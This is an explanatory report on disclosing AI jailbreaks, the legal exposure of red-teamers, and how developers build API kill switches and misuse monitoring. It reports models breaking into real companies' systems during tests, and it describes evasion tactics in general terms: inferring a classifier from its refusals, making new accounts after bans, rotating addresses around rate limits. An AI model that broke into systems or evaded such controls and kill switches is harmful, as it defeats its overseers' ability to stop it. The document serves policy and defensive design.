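Companies that are told about a shared problem at the same time may still disclose it to the public weeks apart. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes a testing failure in May 2026 in which models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems. Irregular, the firm running the tests, told the developers in late July that they were affected. They disclosed the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google disclosing last. OpenAI attributed its incidents to a misconfigured test environment, which had live internet access although the models had been told that they were in a simulation.

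These incidents show what a joint announcement can add, although they did not involve misuse. For weeks, they looked like separate failures by four developers, while the testing firm regarded them as one issue. If four companies separately announced that they had blocked a jailbreak, their customers could likewise miss that a single technique worked on all four, and other developers would have less reason to check their own models for it.

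### A timeline for three developers

In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak works on models from developers A, B and C, and a researcher tells all three on day 0. A has a suitable classifier and can deploy a fix on day 3. B has to test the change in several products and needs until day 14. C has to build a new classifier, which takes until day 45.

A's repair could give the technique away. Some people who look for jailbreaks run the same set of prompts through a model every day. On day 3 they notice that A's model has started refusing several harmless prompts it used to answer. By comparing the refused prompts, they work out what the new classifier detects, and by day 7 they can reproduce the jailbreak. It no longer works on A's model, so they try it on the others. B remains exposed for 7 days and C for 38, a total of 45 days.

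The exposure would have lasted longer if the researcher had told only A. Suppose B and C discover the jailbreak in their logs on day 20 and then need the same 14 and 45 days to repair it. B would be exposed from day 7 to day 34 and C from day 7 to day 65, a combined 85 days. Telling all three at the start cuts that total nearly in half, even though A's repair still reveals the technique.

A could instead hold back its repair until C is ready on day 45. Attackers then couldn't learn about the jailbreak from an early repair, but all three models would stay open to anyone who finds it independently. If an attacker finds it on day 10, each model is exposed for 35 days, or 105 days in total across the three. Waiting leads to less exposure than the original plan only if nobody else finds the jailbreak before day 30. A would also leave its own users at risk for six weeks because a competitor was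 slow.

A better plan is for all three developers to contain the flaw on the same day, even if some repair it later. They agree to act on day 5. A deploys its finished repair, while B and C temporarily disable the affected function or block a wider range of requests than they would like.

| Day | Each developer acts when ready | All three contain the flaw on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All three receive the report | All three receive the report |
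| 3 | A deploys its repair | A finishes its repair but waits |
| 5 | B and C are still working on repairs | A deploys its repair; B and C start temporary blocks |
| 7 | Attackers reproduce the technique and use it on B and C | Attackers are still studying A's change |
| 9 | B and C remain exposed | Attackers reproduce the technique, but the blocks stop it |
| 14 | B deploys its repair | B replaces its block with a repair |
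| 45 | C deploys its repair | C replaces its block with a repair |

Under the joint plan, A's repair exposes nobody if the temporary blocks hold, but B's ordinary users lose some service for 9 days and C's for 40. C might reasonably refuse if the jailbreak does little harm or the function is essential to its customers. The agreement also needs an exception for emergencies. If one company sees attackers using the technique on day 4, it should act immediately and tell the other two.

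The four days for attackers to learn from A's repair is an assumption, and a careful repair might reveal nothing. But Whisper Leak shows that long gaps between visible fixes occur. All three defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested change the size or timing of the traffic, so an observer could have noticed such a change at OpenAI in August and looked for its cause. Microsoft's fix came two months later, and some providers still had none when the researchers published.

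## What may a researcher legally test and publish?

In the United States, a researcher who tries jailbreaks through her own account is unlikely to face federal charges, but the developer can close the account and might be able to sue her. What she may publish depends mostly on what she has signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a non-disclosure agreement for their biological bounties, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

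### Bans and broken contracts

A ban is the most likely penalty, because a developer can impose one without going to court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes two cases. In one, a team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak study, partly because repeated failed attempts got accounts suspended. In the other, Midjourney banned Reid Southen after he reported its image generator's tendency to plagiarise. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

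Researchers without a well-known employer have the most to fear. According to a talk on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, developers give explicit permission mainly to people they have selected, and others worry about losing their accounts or their chance of a job at the company. Many independent testers therefore work on open-weight models such as Meta's, which they can run without an account, so hosted models get less outside testing.

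A jailbreak test usually breaks a contract too. A user accepts the developer's terms of service when she opens an account, and those terms typically forbid her from seeking harmful outputs. The developer could sue for any loss the breach caused. One person's prompts rarely cause much loss, so a lawsuit is unlikely, but the threat may still deter her. After Southen's first report, Midjourney changed its terms to warn that anyone who used the service to try to infringe copyright could face "legal action or a permanent ban".

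### When does testing become hacking?

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, carries both criminal and civil penalties, as the law firm Kaufman & Canoles explains in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Someone with permission to use a database does not break the Act merely by using the database for a forbidden purpose, but may break it by entering parts of the system that are closed to them.

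The following year, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. According to *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, the researcher's sole purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. She must take care to avoid harm, and use what she learns mainly to make that class of system, or its users, safer. Finding flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not count as good faith. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge, but reading another user's emails could be.

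These rules treat two common kinds of AI test differently. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write ransomware has used her own account and seen only the model's output. A researcher who plants text to make an agent leak emails might gain access to a stranger's inbox. She can avoid this by opening two accounts and attacking one from the other.

The policy has large gaps. In Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022), lawyers warn that a defendant cannot rely on it in court and that it does not stop private lawsuits. It also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it without Congress.

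It is also unclear how much AI research counts as security research. A test for ransomware probably does, but a test of whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women may not. HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it by January 2026. That month the company's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said the existing language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

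Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as originally passed, made it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access was unauthorised, with no exception for research. Under that wording, good motives are no defence, so a tester needs the owner's permission.

### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for tests of AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs.

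The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Register advised against the exemption and that the Librarian adopted her advice in full. The Register considered the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. But she thought the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. She also found that the techniques the researchers described were probably not circumvention.

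| Technique | Circumvention? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Probably not | Valid login details satisfy the access check |
| Spacing out requests to stay within a rate limit | Probably not | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
| Changing internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not | Such a limit does not effectively control access to a work |
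| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system appears to process them like any other prompt |
| Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards | Probably not | Even innocent fine-tuning can have this effect |
| Breaking into the login system | Possibly | Passwords and API keys are standard access controls |

The reasoning about jailbreaks depends on what a safeguard does. A password check keeps out everyone who lacks the password, whereas a classifier blocks some prompts and lets through a practically unlimited variety of others, so it does not require anything in particular before granting access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. It thought that prompting a model to reveal a system prompt it had been trained to keep secret would be circumvention.

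A Copyright Office official told IPWatchdog that the refusal to exempt AI security research was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Register of Copyrights also worried that an exemption could imply that researchers outside it were breaking the law.

This means the refusal can still help jailbreak researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* suggests that a researcher threatened under section 1201 might now be able to show that the threat is baseless. But the decision does not give researchers immunity or settle whether the same act breaks the CFAA. The Register stressed that she was not approving the creation of new accounts after a ban. A company could argue that a banned user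 no longer has any permission to use its computers, whatever login details they have.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) groups the new exemption requests into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and any exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue. That exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, which limits its use for testing a hosted model without permission.

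### What does a safe harbour promise?

A safe harbour is a company's promise that it authorises good-faith research within stated rules and will not take legal action over it. Because liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depends on whether access was authorised, the promise can also help a researcher if a prosecutor considers charging her. But the company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case or waive anyone else's right to sue.

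A bank that offers a safe harbour for its chatbot promises not to sue researchers who jailbreak it. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company has made no such promise. GitHub, which hosts software projects, handles this problem in its own bounty programme by withholding a report from an affected third party until that party commits not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission.

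In March 2024, Longpre and other researchers called on AI developers to adopt a voluntary safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access to the model. That June, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued to policymakers that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening bans. Eight months later, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

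On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* extends the usual protection for security research to tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. A company that adopts it also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne advises companies against deciding alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and against withdrawing protection afterwards because of a disagreement. However, adopting the safe harbour does not widen a bounty's scope, so a company can welcome AI research in general and still exclude jailbreaks.

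The safe harbour Anthropic wrote for its security bounty is weaker on this point. The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. It does not promise to keep a researcher's account open. The policy also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites people to email them to a separate address, so it is unclear whether the promise not to take legal action covers someone who does. Anthropic's separate disclosure programme, which ran until May 2026, had the same ambiguity and excluded adversarial testing of its models.

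Researchers accepted into Anthropic's model safety bounty are in a much better position, because Anthropic authorises their tests in advance. OpenAI also selects many of its testers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets applicants to its testing network and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. So the clearest protection for jailbreak research still goes mostly to people the developers choose. A public safe harbour for this research would help everyone else if it also protected their accounts.

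### What participants agree to keep secret

In exchange for that protection, accepted researchers give up much of their freedom to publish. Anthropic allows participants in its biological bounty to reveal that the programme exists and that they take part. They need its permission to disclose a jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. These restrictions have no end date and remain in force after the jailbreak is fixed.

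Anthropic may use, share and publish participants' submissions indefinitely, without further obligation to them. A researcher who spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak may not describe it in a job application, even though Anthropic can describe it in a paper. An independent tester might well decide that $35,000 is too little under these terms.

OpenAI makes everyone it accepts into its biological bounty sign an NDA. Anthropic's public security bounty has looser terms. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but they must wait for its written confirmation before publishing. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation.

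### Secrecy or publication?

The best argument for secrecy is that a jailbreak prompt works for anyone who can copy it. A published security hole may take skill to exploit, whereas a novice could use a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within minutes of its publication. But a researcher can publish a finding without the prompt. The papers that the Copyright Office reviewed show several ways to limit the danger, such as abbreviating harmful outputs or giving only a few examples. The AI Security Institute has published how long its experts took to break OpenAI's safeguards, but not the jailbreaks they used.

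Developers can answer that when a repair is partial, even a general description of the flaw helps attackers work out what to reword. This is a good reason to withhold the method for longer than for a conventional software flaw, but not to hide the flaw's existence, because hardly any repair of a model is complete and the secrecy would be permanent.

Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. A company that advertises thousands of hours of testing should expect questions about what the testers found, and an NDA can prevent the best-informed people from answering. Private review by a government institute is a partial substitute because it brings in expertise, but customers and other researchers still have to trust a summary.

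The prospect of publication also presses slow developers to fix flaws. When Microsoft's researchers disclosed the Whisper Leak flaw, some providers had not fixed it despite having had five months to do so. Pressure can lead to a hasty repair, such as a classifier that blocks most security work to stop one jailbreak. That is a real drawback, but a developer can narrow the block later, and without pressure it may never start on a repair.

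The last argument for publication is that it warns other developers whose models share the flaw. It warns attackers at the same time, so private notice is better when the researcher knows whom to contact, but she must be free to give it. Anthropic's security bounty expressly lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, and both companies' biological bounties could reasonably do the same. The narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would keep nearly all the benefit of secrecy, provided it also covered the test questions.

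### Would a deadline help?

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the vendor 90 days to fix it, then publish whether or not the fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security holes, made this period well known. A deadline is a sensible compromise because it gives the vendor time to work but stops it from suppressing the finding by doing nothing.

Ninety days is a poor fit for AI models, however. The usual period gives developers time to write and test a patch, and customers time to install it. The developer of a hosted model can update a classifier for every user at once, sometimes within days. If a jailbreak gives novices reliable help with a biological weapon, three months would be far too long to wait before containing it.

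For other flaws, 90 days may be too short. Suppose that by day 90 a developer has blocked the reported prompt, but a reworded version still works once in ten attempts. Publishing the full technique would still be dangerous, because an attacker could keep trying until it worked. With an open-weight model, the problem is permanent, because the developer cannot make people replace the copies they have already downloaded.

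The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a disclosure deadline expires. OpenAI planned to drop GPT-5.5 from its biological bounty after 27 July 2026. A 90-day deadline on a jailbreak reported on 20 July would have expired on 18 October. By then, it would have been more useful to know whether the technique worked on GPT-5.6.

Separate deadlines for different kinds of information would work better. A researcher might tell every affected developer immediately and, after 30 days, publish a general account covering the affected models, the severity of the problem and the progress of repairs. She would release the method only after new tests showed that close variants no longer worked on any of those models, and for biological weapons she might never release it. She and the developer could agree to extend the 30 days, but she would not have to wait longer if the developer didn't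 reply.

She should state these dates in her first report and keep them separate from any request for money. Both the Justice Department's policy and Anthropic's safe harbour exclude extortion. She can state a policy such as "I publish general findings after 30 days", but if she says "pay me or I publish", she could lose every protection described above. None of this overrides an NDA, so she needs to settle the dates before signing one.

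### Sexual material involving children

Sexual images of children need different handling because the evidence itself can be illegal. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such images, real or synthetic, may be an offence. They describe these as strict-liability cases, meaning that good intentions may not be a defence. A company's safe harbour doesn't remove this risk, since a company cannot give permission to break the criminal law.

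Bounty hunters are normally advised to save the model's full output, repeat the attack to measure how often it works, and send staff the results. This advice is dangerous if the output is an illegal image, because a tester who follows it keeps the image, makes more and distributes them. She may also expose the staff who open her report to legal risk and distressing material.

Few reporting systems tell people how to handle illegal content. Of the twelve that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database included such guidance in its form, although Google separately directs researchers to its page for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI has a screening question meant to stop people from uploading such content as evidence.

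Researchers should not try to generate child sexual abuse material to test a safeguard. If a model produces it unexpectedly, the safest course is to stop at once, without taking a screenshot, forwarding the image or repeating the prompt. The researcher can note the time, product, model and account, describe in words what happened, and then contact the official channel in her country, such as the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. If the software automatically saved a copy, she should ask that organisation or a lawyer what to do with it.

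The researcher should also tell the developer, through its channel for illegal content, without attaching anything. For a hosted model, the time and account name may be enough for authorised staff to find the request in their logs and investigate without being sent the image.

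## How does an API kill switch work?

An API kill switch is a stored setting, or flag, that a developer's servers check before they run a request. If the flag is set to off, the servers return an error or send the request to a fallback. Developers can cut off a single user, one function or a whole model this way. Changing the flag takes seconds, but misuse can continue for an hour or more if servers check it only when a session begins.

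### Levels of control

In 2023, little public work existed on how to restrict a dangerous model after its release. O'Brien and colleagues listed the options, which they called deployment corrections, in five groups:

- User-based restrictions block particular people or limit access to an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- Capability restrictions include filtering outputs, turning off fine-tuning and reducing the amount of text the model can take into account.
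- Use case restrictions ban risky applications or stop the model from using tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to its servers and destroying it.

A developer can combine these. It might leave fine-tuning on for outside auditors, for example, and turn it off for everyone else.

Engineers also have to decide where in the system a kill switch acts, because that determines how many innocent people lose service.

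| Level | Example | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A classifier blocks one question to Fable 5 | The person who asked, for that question |
| Conversation | OpenAI stops an agent partway through a task | The user who set the task |
| User | OpenAI blocks one user of a customer's product | That user |
| Organisation | OpenAI ends a customer's access to GPT-5 | All the customer's users |
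| Feature | OpenAI turned off web browsing in ChatGPT in 2023 | Everyone who used the function |
| Model | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 | Everyone who used the model |
| Whole service | A developer stops accepting any API requests | All its customers |

It is usually best to cut off access at the narrowest level that stops the misuse, but a switch can block a particular group only if the servers have data that identifies its members. In June 2026, a government order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

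A developer that has already prepared a list of approved customers can keep a model running for hospitals or power companies while cutting off everyone else. This does not always work. In one hypothetical incident that O'Brien and his co-authors describe, attackers use a leaked model to get past another company's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue through them.

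### Requests and conversations

Request-level blocks happen constantly and need no decision by staff. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the API returns a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Software that checks only for errors could therefore treat an empty refusal as an answer.

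When a request is blocked, the customer can often get an answer from a weaker model. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it announced that it would notify users of a block and send the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The fallback now varies by subject. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5. The Claude apps switch models automatically, but API customers must set up the fallback themselves. They can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback for each category or choose up to three models themselves. Anthropic recommends no fallback for some categories, so the refusal stands.

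Telling users about the switch to a weaker model also tells an attacker that a classifier has reacted, so the attacker can try another wording. O'Brien and his co-authors note that security teams sometimes avoid alerting intruders so that they can study them. But a silent switch would mislead every innocent user whose request a classifier blocked by mistake. For example, a programmer might release software with a serious security flaw because she believed that Fable 5 had checked her code when a weaker model had.

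Anthropic also charges for blocked biology requests, even when the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at the same stage. Anthropic limits the charge to categories in which it measures few false positives, so the difference suggests that its cyber classifiers block more harmless requests.

Stopping a conversation is harder, because an agent may act before it is stopped. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that watches for agents that misinterpret their instructions and, for instance, delete data. It targets malfunctions rather than misuse, but a switch against misuse would face the same difficulties. The system runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so the agent may have deleted the data before the system reacts. When the system blocks the conversation, the customer's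 software gets an error with a specific code and should stop the task without retrying. OpenAI provides no general way to resume the conversation.

OpenAI can also send the customer an alert that includes a field called "request_paused". If the field is true, OpenAI has registered the block, but this doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. Staff who turn off a function with any kill switch should likewise check that it is off by trying to use it.

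The system's coverage also depends on how a customer connects. OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the requests include enough context to show that they belong together. Otherwise, it can send alerts but not stop the agent. It does not apply this monitoring to requests through its Chat Completions API. An engineer who adds a switch to one API therefore has to check every other route to the same model.

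Customers can install their own switches. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells one that halts a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work, so the agent can no longer log in to anything. This should limit the damage even if the agent keeps running.

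### Users and organisations

OpenAI restricts suspected users in stages. Its *Safety checks* describes these restrictions for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An answer normally appears piece by piece as the model writes it. For a suspected user, OpenAI may hold the answer back while it runs further checks, and show none of it if it fails.

If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that person's safety identifier, a code that a customer attaches to each user's requests. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. OpenAI also monitors each customer's traffic as a whole. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets errors and a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the customer loses access to GPT-5.

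Safety identifiers are optional, but they can prevent one person's misuse from cutting off other users. Suppose 50,000 people use a bank's chatbot, and one of them keeps asking how to make a pathogen more infectious. If the bank sends identifiers, OpenAI can block that person. If it doesn't, OpenAI sees only requests from the bank, and all 50,000 people could lose the chatbot. The bank must also stop the blocked person from opening a new account, and it must send the same identifier separately through each API it uses, because identifiers don't carry over from one to another.

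OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which is a serious weakness because the system sometimes makes mistakes. The bank could give a wrongly blocked customer a new identifier, but it could just as easily readmit a guilty customer that way.

The restrictions for cyber misuse are easier to reverse. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes them as temporary and says customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI cuts off an individual user only after human review and warnings. For organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, presumably because it has less history from which to judge a user's behaviour.

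Short of a ban, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on an account that sends many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity. The checks cover everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. They can apply across ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a user flagged in one can't avoid them by switching to the other.

### Inside a feature-level switch

In the hypothetical ransomware case, the developer used a kill switch to turn off code execution. The main parts of such a switch are simple.

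The first part is the flag, a record in a central store that gives the function's name, whether it is on, and for whom. The engineer on duty switches it off for all customers. The store records her name, the time, her reason and the previous setting in an audit log. Colleagues who see errors later can then tell a deliberate shutdown from a fault and know which setting to restore.

Requests arrive at gateway servers, which check each customer's credentials and forward the requests to the model. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the flag and refreshes it every 30 seconds, because checking the central store for every request would slow down all requests and make them depend on the store.

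When a request that needs code execution arrives, the gateway checks its copy of the flag and refuses the request if code execution is switched off. The service that runs the code should make the same check, because work can reach it by other routes, such as an old version of the API or a queue of overnight jobs. If only the gateway checked, jobs that an attacker had queued before the shutdown would still run.

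The refusal needs a defined form that customers' software can handle. OpenAI advises customers to check the error code rather than the message's wording, which may change. A vague error such as "server busy" would make most software try again, and thousands of programs retrying every few seconds could overload the gateways.

If the developer shuts off a whole model rather than one function, the fallback model needs enough capacity for the extra traffic. If the disabled model handled 10,000 requests a minute and the weaker fallback model has room for only 4,000 more, 6,000 requests a minute will fail. Anthropic warns customers about a smaller version of this problem, in which they get the original refusal because the fallback model is overloaded or they have reached their usage limit.

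Finally, staff need a way to lift a block that they have tested before an emergency. Some effects can continue after the block is lifted. For about an hour after a conversation falls back to a weaker model, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. As a result, some users could still get the weaker model's answers for up to about an hour after Anthropic corrected an overly strict classifier.

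### How long does misuse continue after the switch?

In this example, the gateways refresh the flag every 30 seconds. A customer's software logs in to start a 60-minute session and receives an access token, a temporary pass that it shows with each request and must renew every 15 minutes. The developer can check the flag at login, at each token renewal or at each request. An attacker who is already logged in sends one request every five seconds.

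| When servers check the flag | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Most requests the attacker can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a session starts | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 720 |
| When a token is renewed | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 180 |
| On every request | 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 6 |

The averages assume that sessions, renewals and refreshes are spread evenly over time. The delays in the first two rows can also be up to 30 seconds longer, because a session or token may begin after the engineer changes the flag but before the gateway refreshes its copy.

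Checking every request instead of every session cuts the longest exposure by more than 99%. This adds little work, since the gateway only reads a value in its own memory. Further gains are small. If gateways refreshed every five seconds, the attacker could send one request instead of six, but the central store would have to answer six times as many lookups.

A check on every request doesn't stop work that has already started. An agent might accept a task one second before the shutdown and spend the next 40 minutes breaking into a company's network without sending a new request through the gateway. The developer has to make the system check the flag again before each action. If an action takes at most 20 seconds and the refresh takes up to 30, the agent will stop within about 50 seconds of the shutdown.

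An abrupt stop can also do damage. A legitimate agent moving a customer's records from one database to another could leave them split between the two. A developer can reduce this risk by letting an agent finish or reverse its current action before it stops, though the developer would want to immediately stop an agent that is writing ransomware.

### What if the servers can't read the flag?

A gateway will eventually lose contact with the central store and be unable to run its check. The check fails open if the gateway then lets requests through, and fails closed if the gateway blocks them. Suppose the store is unreachable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the developer has functions switched off for a total of 20 hours a year. If the outages and the shutoffs are unrelated, they overlap for an average of about one minute a year. A switch that failed closed would therefore block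 customers' requests for about nine hours a year to prevent about one minute in which switched-off functions could be used.

For most functions, failing closed (blocking requests when the check cannot reach its store) does more harm than good. But an outage and an attack may well be related, because an attacker who knew that the check failed open would have a reason to overload the store. For a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, even one minute of failing open could be too long. OpenAI recommends failing closed when customers' agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions and the system that reviews those actions is unavailable.

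Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, prefers a third option, which it calls "fail stale". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company's systems now keep using the last good settings where possible. If they can't, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. For a kill switch, the advantage over failing open is that if the developer has already turned off code execution and the store then crashes, code execution stays off.

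A gateway might lose contact with the flag store just before the engineer changes the flag and go on running the function indefinitely. The developer can prevent this by giving the gateway's stored copy of the flag an expiry time. If the gateway has had no update for five minutes, it could block dangerous functions and leave harmless ones running. Customers would not notice a brief outage of the store, and a dangerous function could run for at most five minutes after the engineer switched it off.

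### Copies on other companies' clouds

A developer's switch works only on the servers that read its flag. Anthropic also offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When it brought back Fable 5, Anthropic restored the model on its own apps and API first and promised to restore it on the three clouds as quickly as possible. The model evidently had to be turned on separately for each cloud, and it may have to be shut down separately too.

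When several companies offer the same model, misuse can continue until the slowest one disables it. For example, a developer might be able to disable a model on its own API in 30 seconds, while one cloud partner checks the developer's shutdown flag every five minutes and another needs a telephone call and an engineer's approval, which takes two hours. An attacker with an account at each company could keep working for two hours. If the developer blocks only the attacker's account, the misuse may continue for even longer, because the partners might not know about the ban.

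The fallback may also differ between clouds. Anthropic's API can automatically pass a blocked request to a weaker model, as can a version of the service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. Customers on the other clouds must build the retry into their own software. A shutdown that seems to go smoothly on the developer's API could therefore break a product that uses the same model through another cloud.

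O'Brien and his co-authors recommend that developers agree on procedures with any partner that holds a copy of a model or supplies the computers it runs on. They also want contracts to give developers the right to restrict access, and to require safety-critical customers to have a backup, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators. These agreements have to exist beforehand because a flag reaches the gateways in 30 seconds, which is too little time for a hospital, for example, to recruit operators.

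### Two outages in ordinary software

Cloud companies have used switches of this kind for years and have published detailed accounts of what went wrong with them. Google Cloud had a major outage on 12 June 2025. It disrupted Ventrata's checkout system, so Ventrata reproduced Google's full report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, software that checks whether each API request is authorised and within its quota, much like an AI developer's gateway.

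Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it region by region, but the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release did not expose the fault. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere.

Engineers had built a "red button" for turning off the new check, and using it ended the crashes. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the button ready to roll out after about 25, and finished the rollout within 40. This was much slower than changing a flag that servers already read. Google acknowledged that it should have put the new check behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn it on gradually and catch the problem in testing.

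Recovery took longer in the largest regions. The restarted copies of Service Control overloaded a shared database by all querying it at once, so one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. An AI developer that restored a popular model to all users at once could cause a similar overload. The outage also took down Google's status page, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour. A developer should therefore host its status page separately from the service it can switch off.

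Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 is the clearer warning about kill switches, because using one caused it. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were gradually rolling out a higher limit on how much data its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Nobody needed the tool then and it had no effect on customers, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch.

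Cloudflare had used that switch successfully several times, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule that ran another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but because of a mistake that had been in the code for years, a later step still looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the software returned errors instead of web pages.

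The switch reached Cloudflare's entire network within about a minute. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Staff declared an incident after three minutes, prompted by automated alerts, but took another 21 minutes to begin reversing the change. Service returned after about 25 minutes in total.

A gradual rollout would probably have limited the damage. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases most settings in stages, including flags like the one involved in December, checks for errors and automatically reverses bad changes. Flags can also be changed by mistake. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google Cloud accidentally disabled a feature flag, which disrupted some services for 8 hours and 42 minutes (Google Cloud, 2025).

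Gradual rollout, however, slows the response to misuse. If a developer turns off a function on 1% of servers, waits five minutes, moves to 10% and waits another five, the other 90% keep running the function for at least ten minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a narrow jailbreak that produces weak malware, but not for a universal jailbreak that gives reliable help with a biological weapon.

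The developer can avoid most of this conflict by rehearsing. Every few months, during a quiet period, staff could turn off each function on a small share of servers and fix whatever breaks. They could then use the switch everywhere at once in an emergency with much less risk. The Cloudflare outage shows that staff need to rehearse each kind of switch separately, since years of success with other rules had not exposed the problem with this one.

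Staff also need to be able to reach the switch. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a large outage could lock out the engineers who have to repair it. The company has built backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. An AI developer could have the same problem if it shut down models that its own engineers rely on to run its systems.

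### Who may pull the switch?

Many factories let any worker stop the production line. O'Brien and his co-authors cite Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull when they notice a defect, and Amazon's version, which lets customer service staff withdraw a faulty product from sale. They recommend that AI developers settle in advance who has this authority, including who decides if the senior people are unavailable, but they don't say how to divide it.

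A sensible rule is to make stopping easier than restarting. An engineer who wrongly turns off code execution at 3 a.m. deprives customers of some service until somebody corrects the mistake, but making her wake three executives first would give an attacker more time. Restarting is less urgent, so it can require more people. COVID-19 vaccine trials worked similarly. Either a trial's safety board or the company could pause it, but AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

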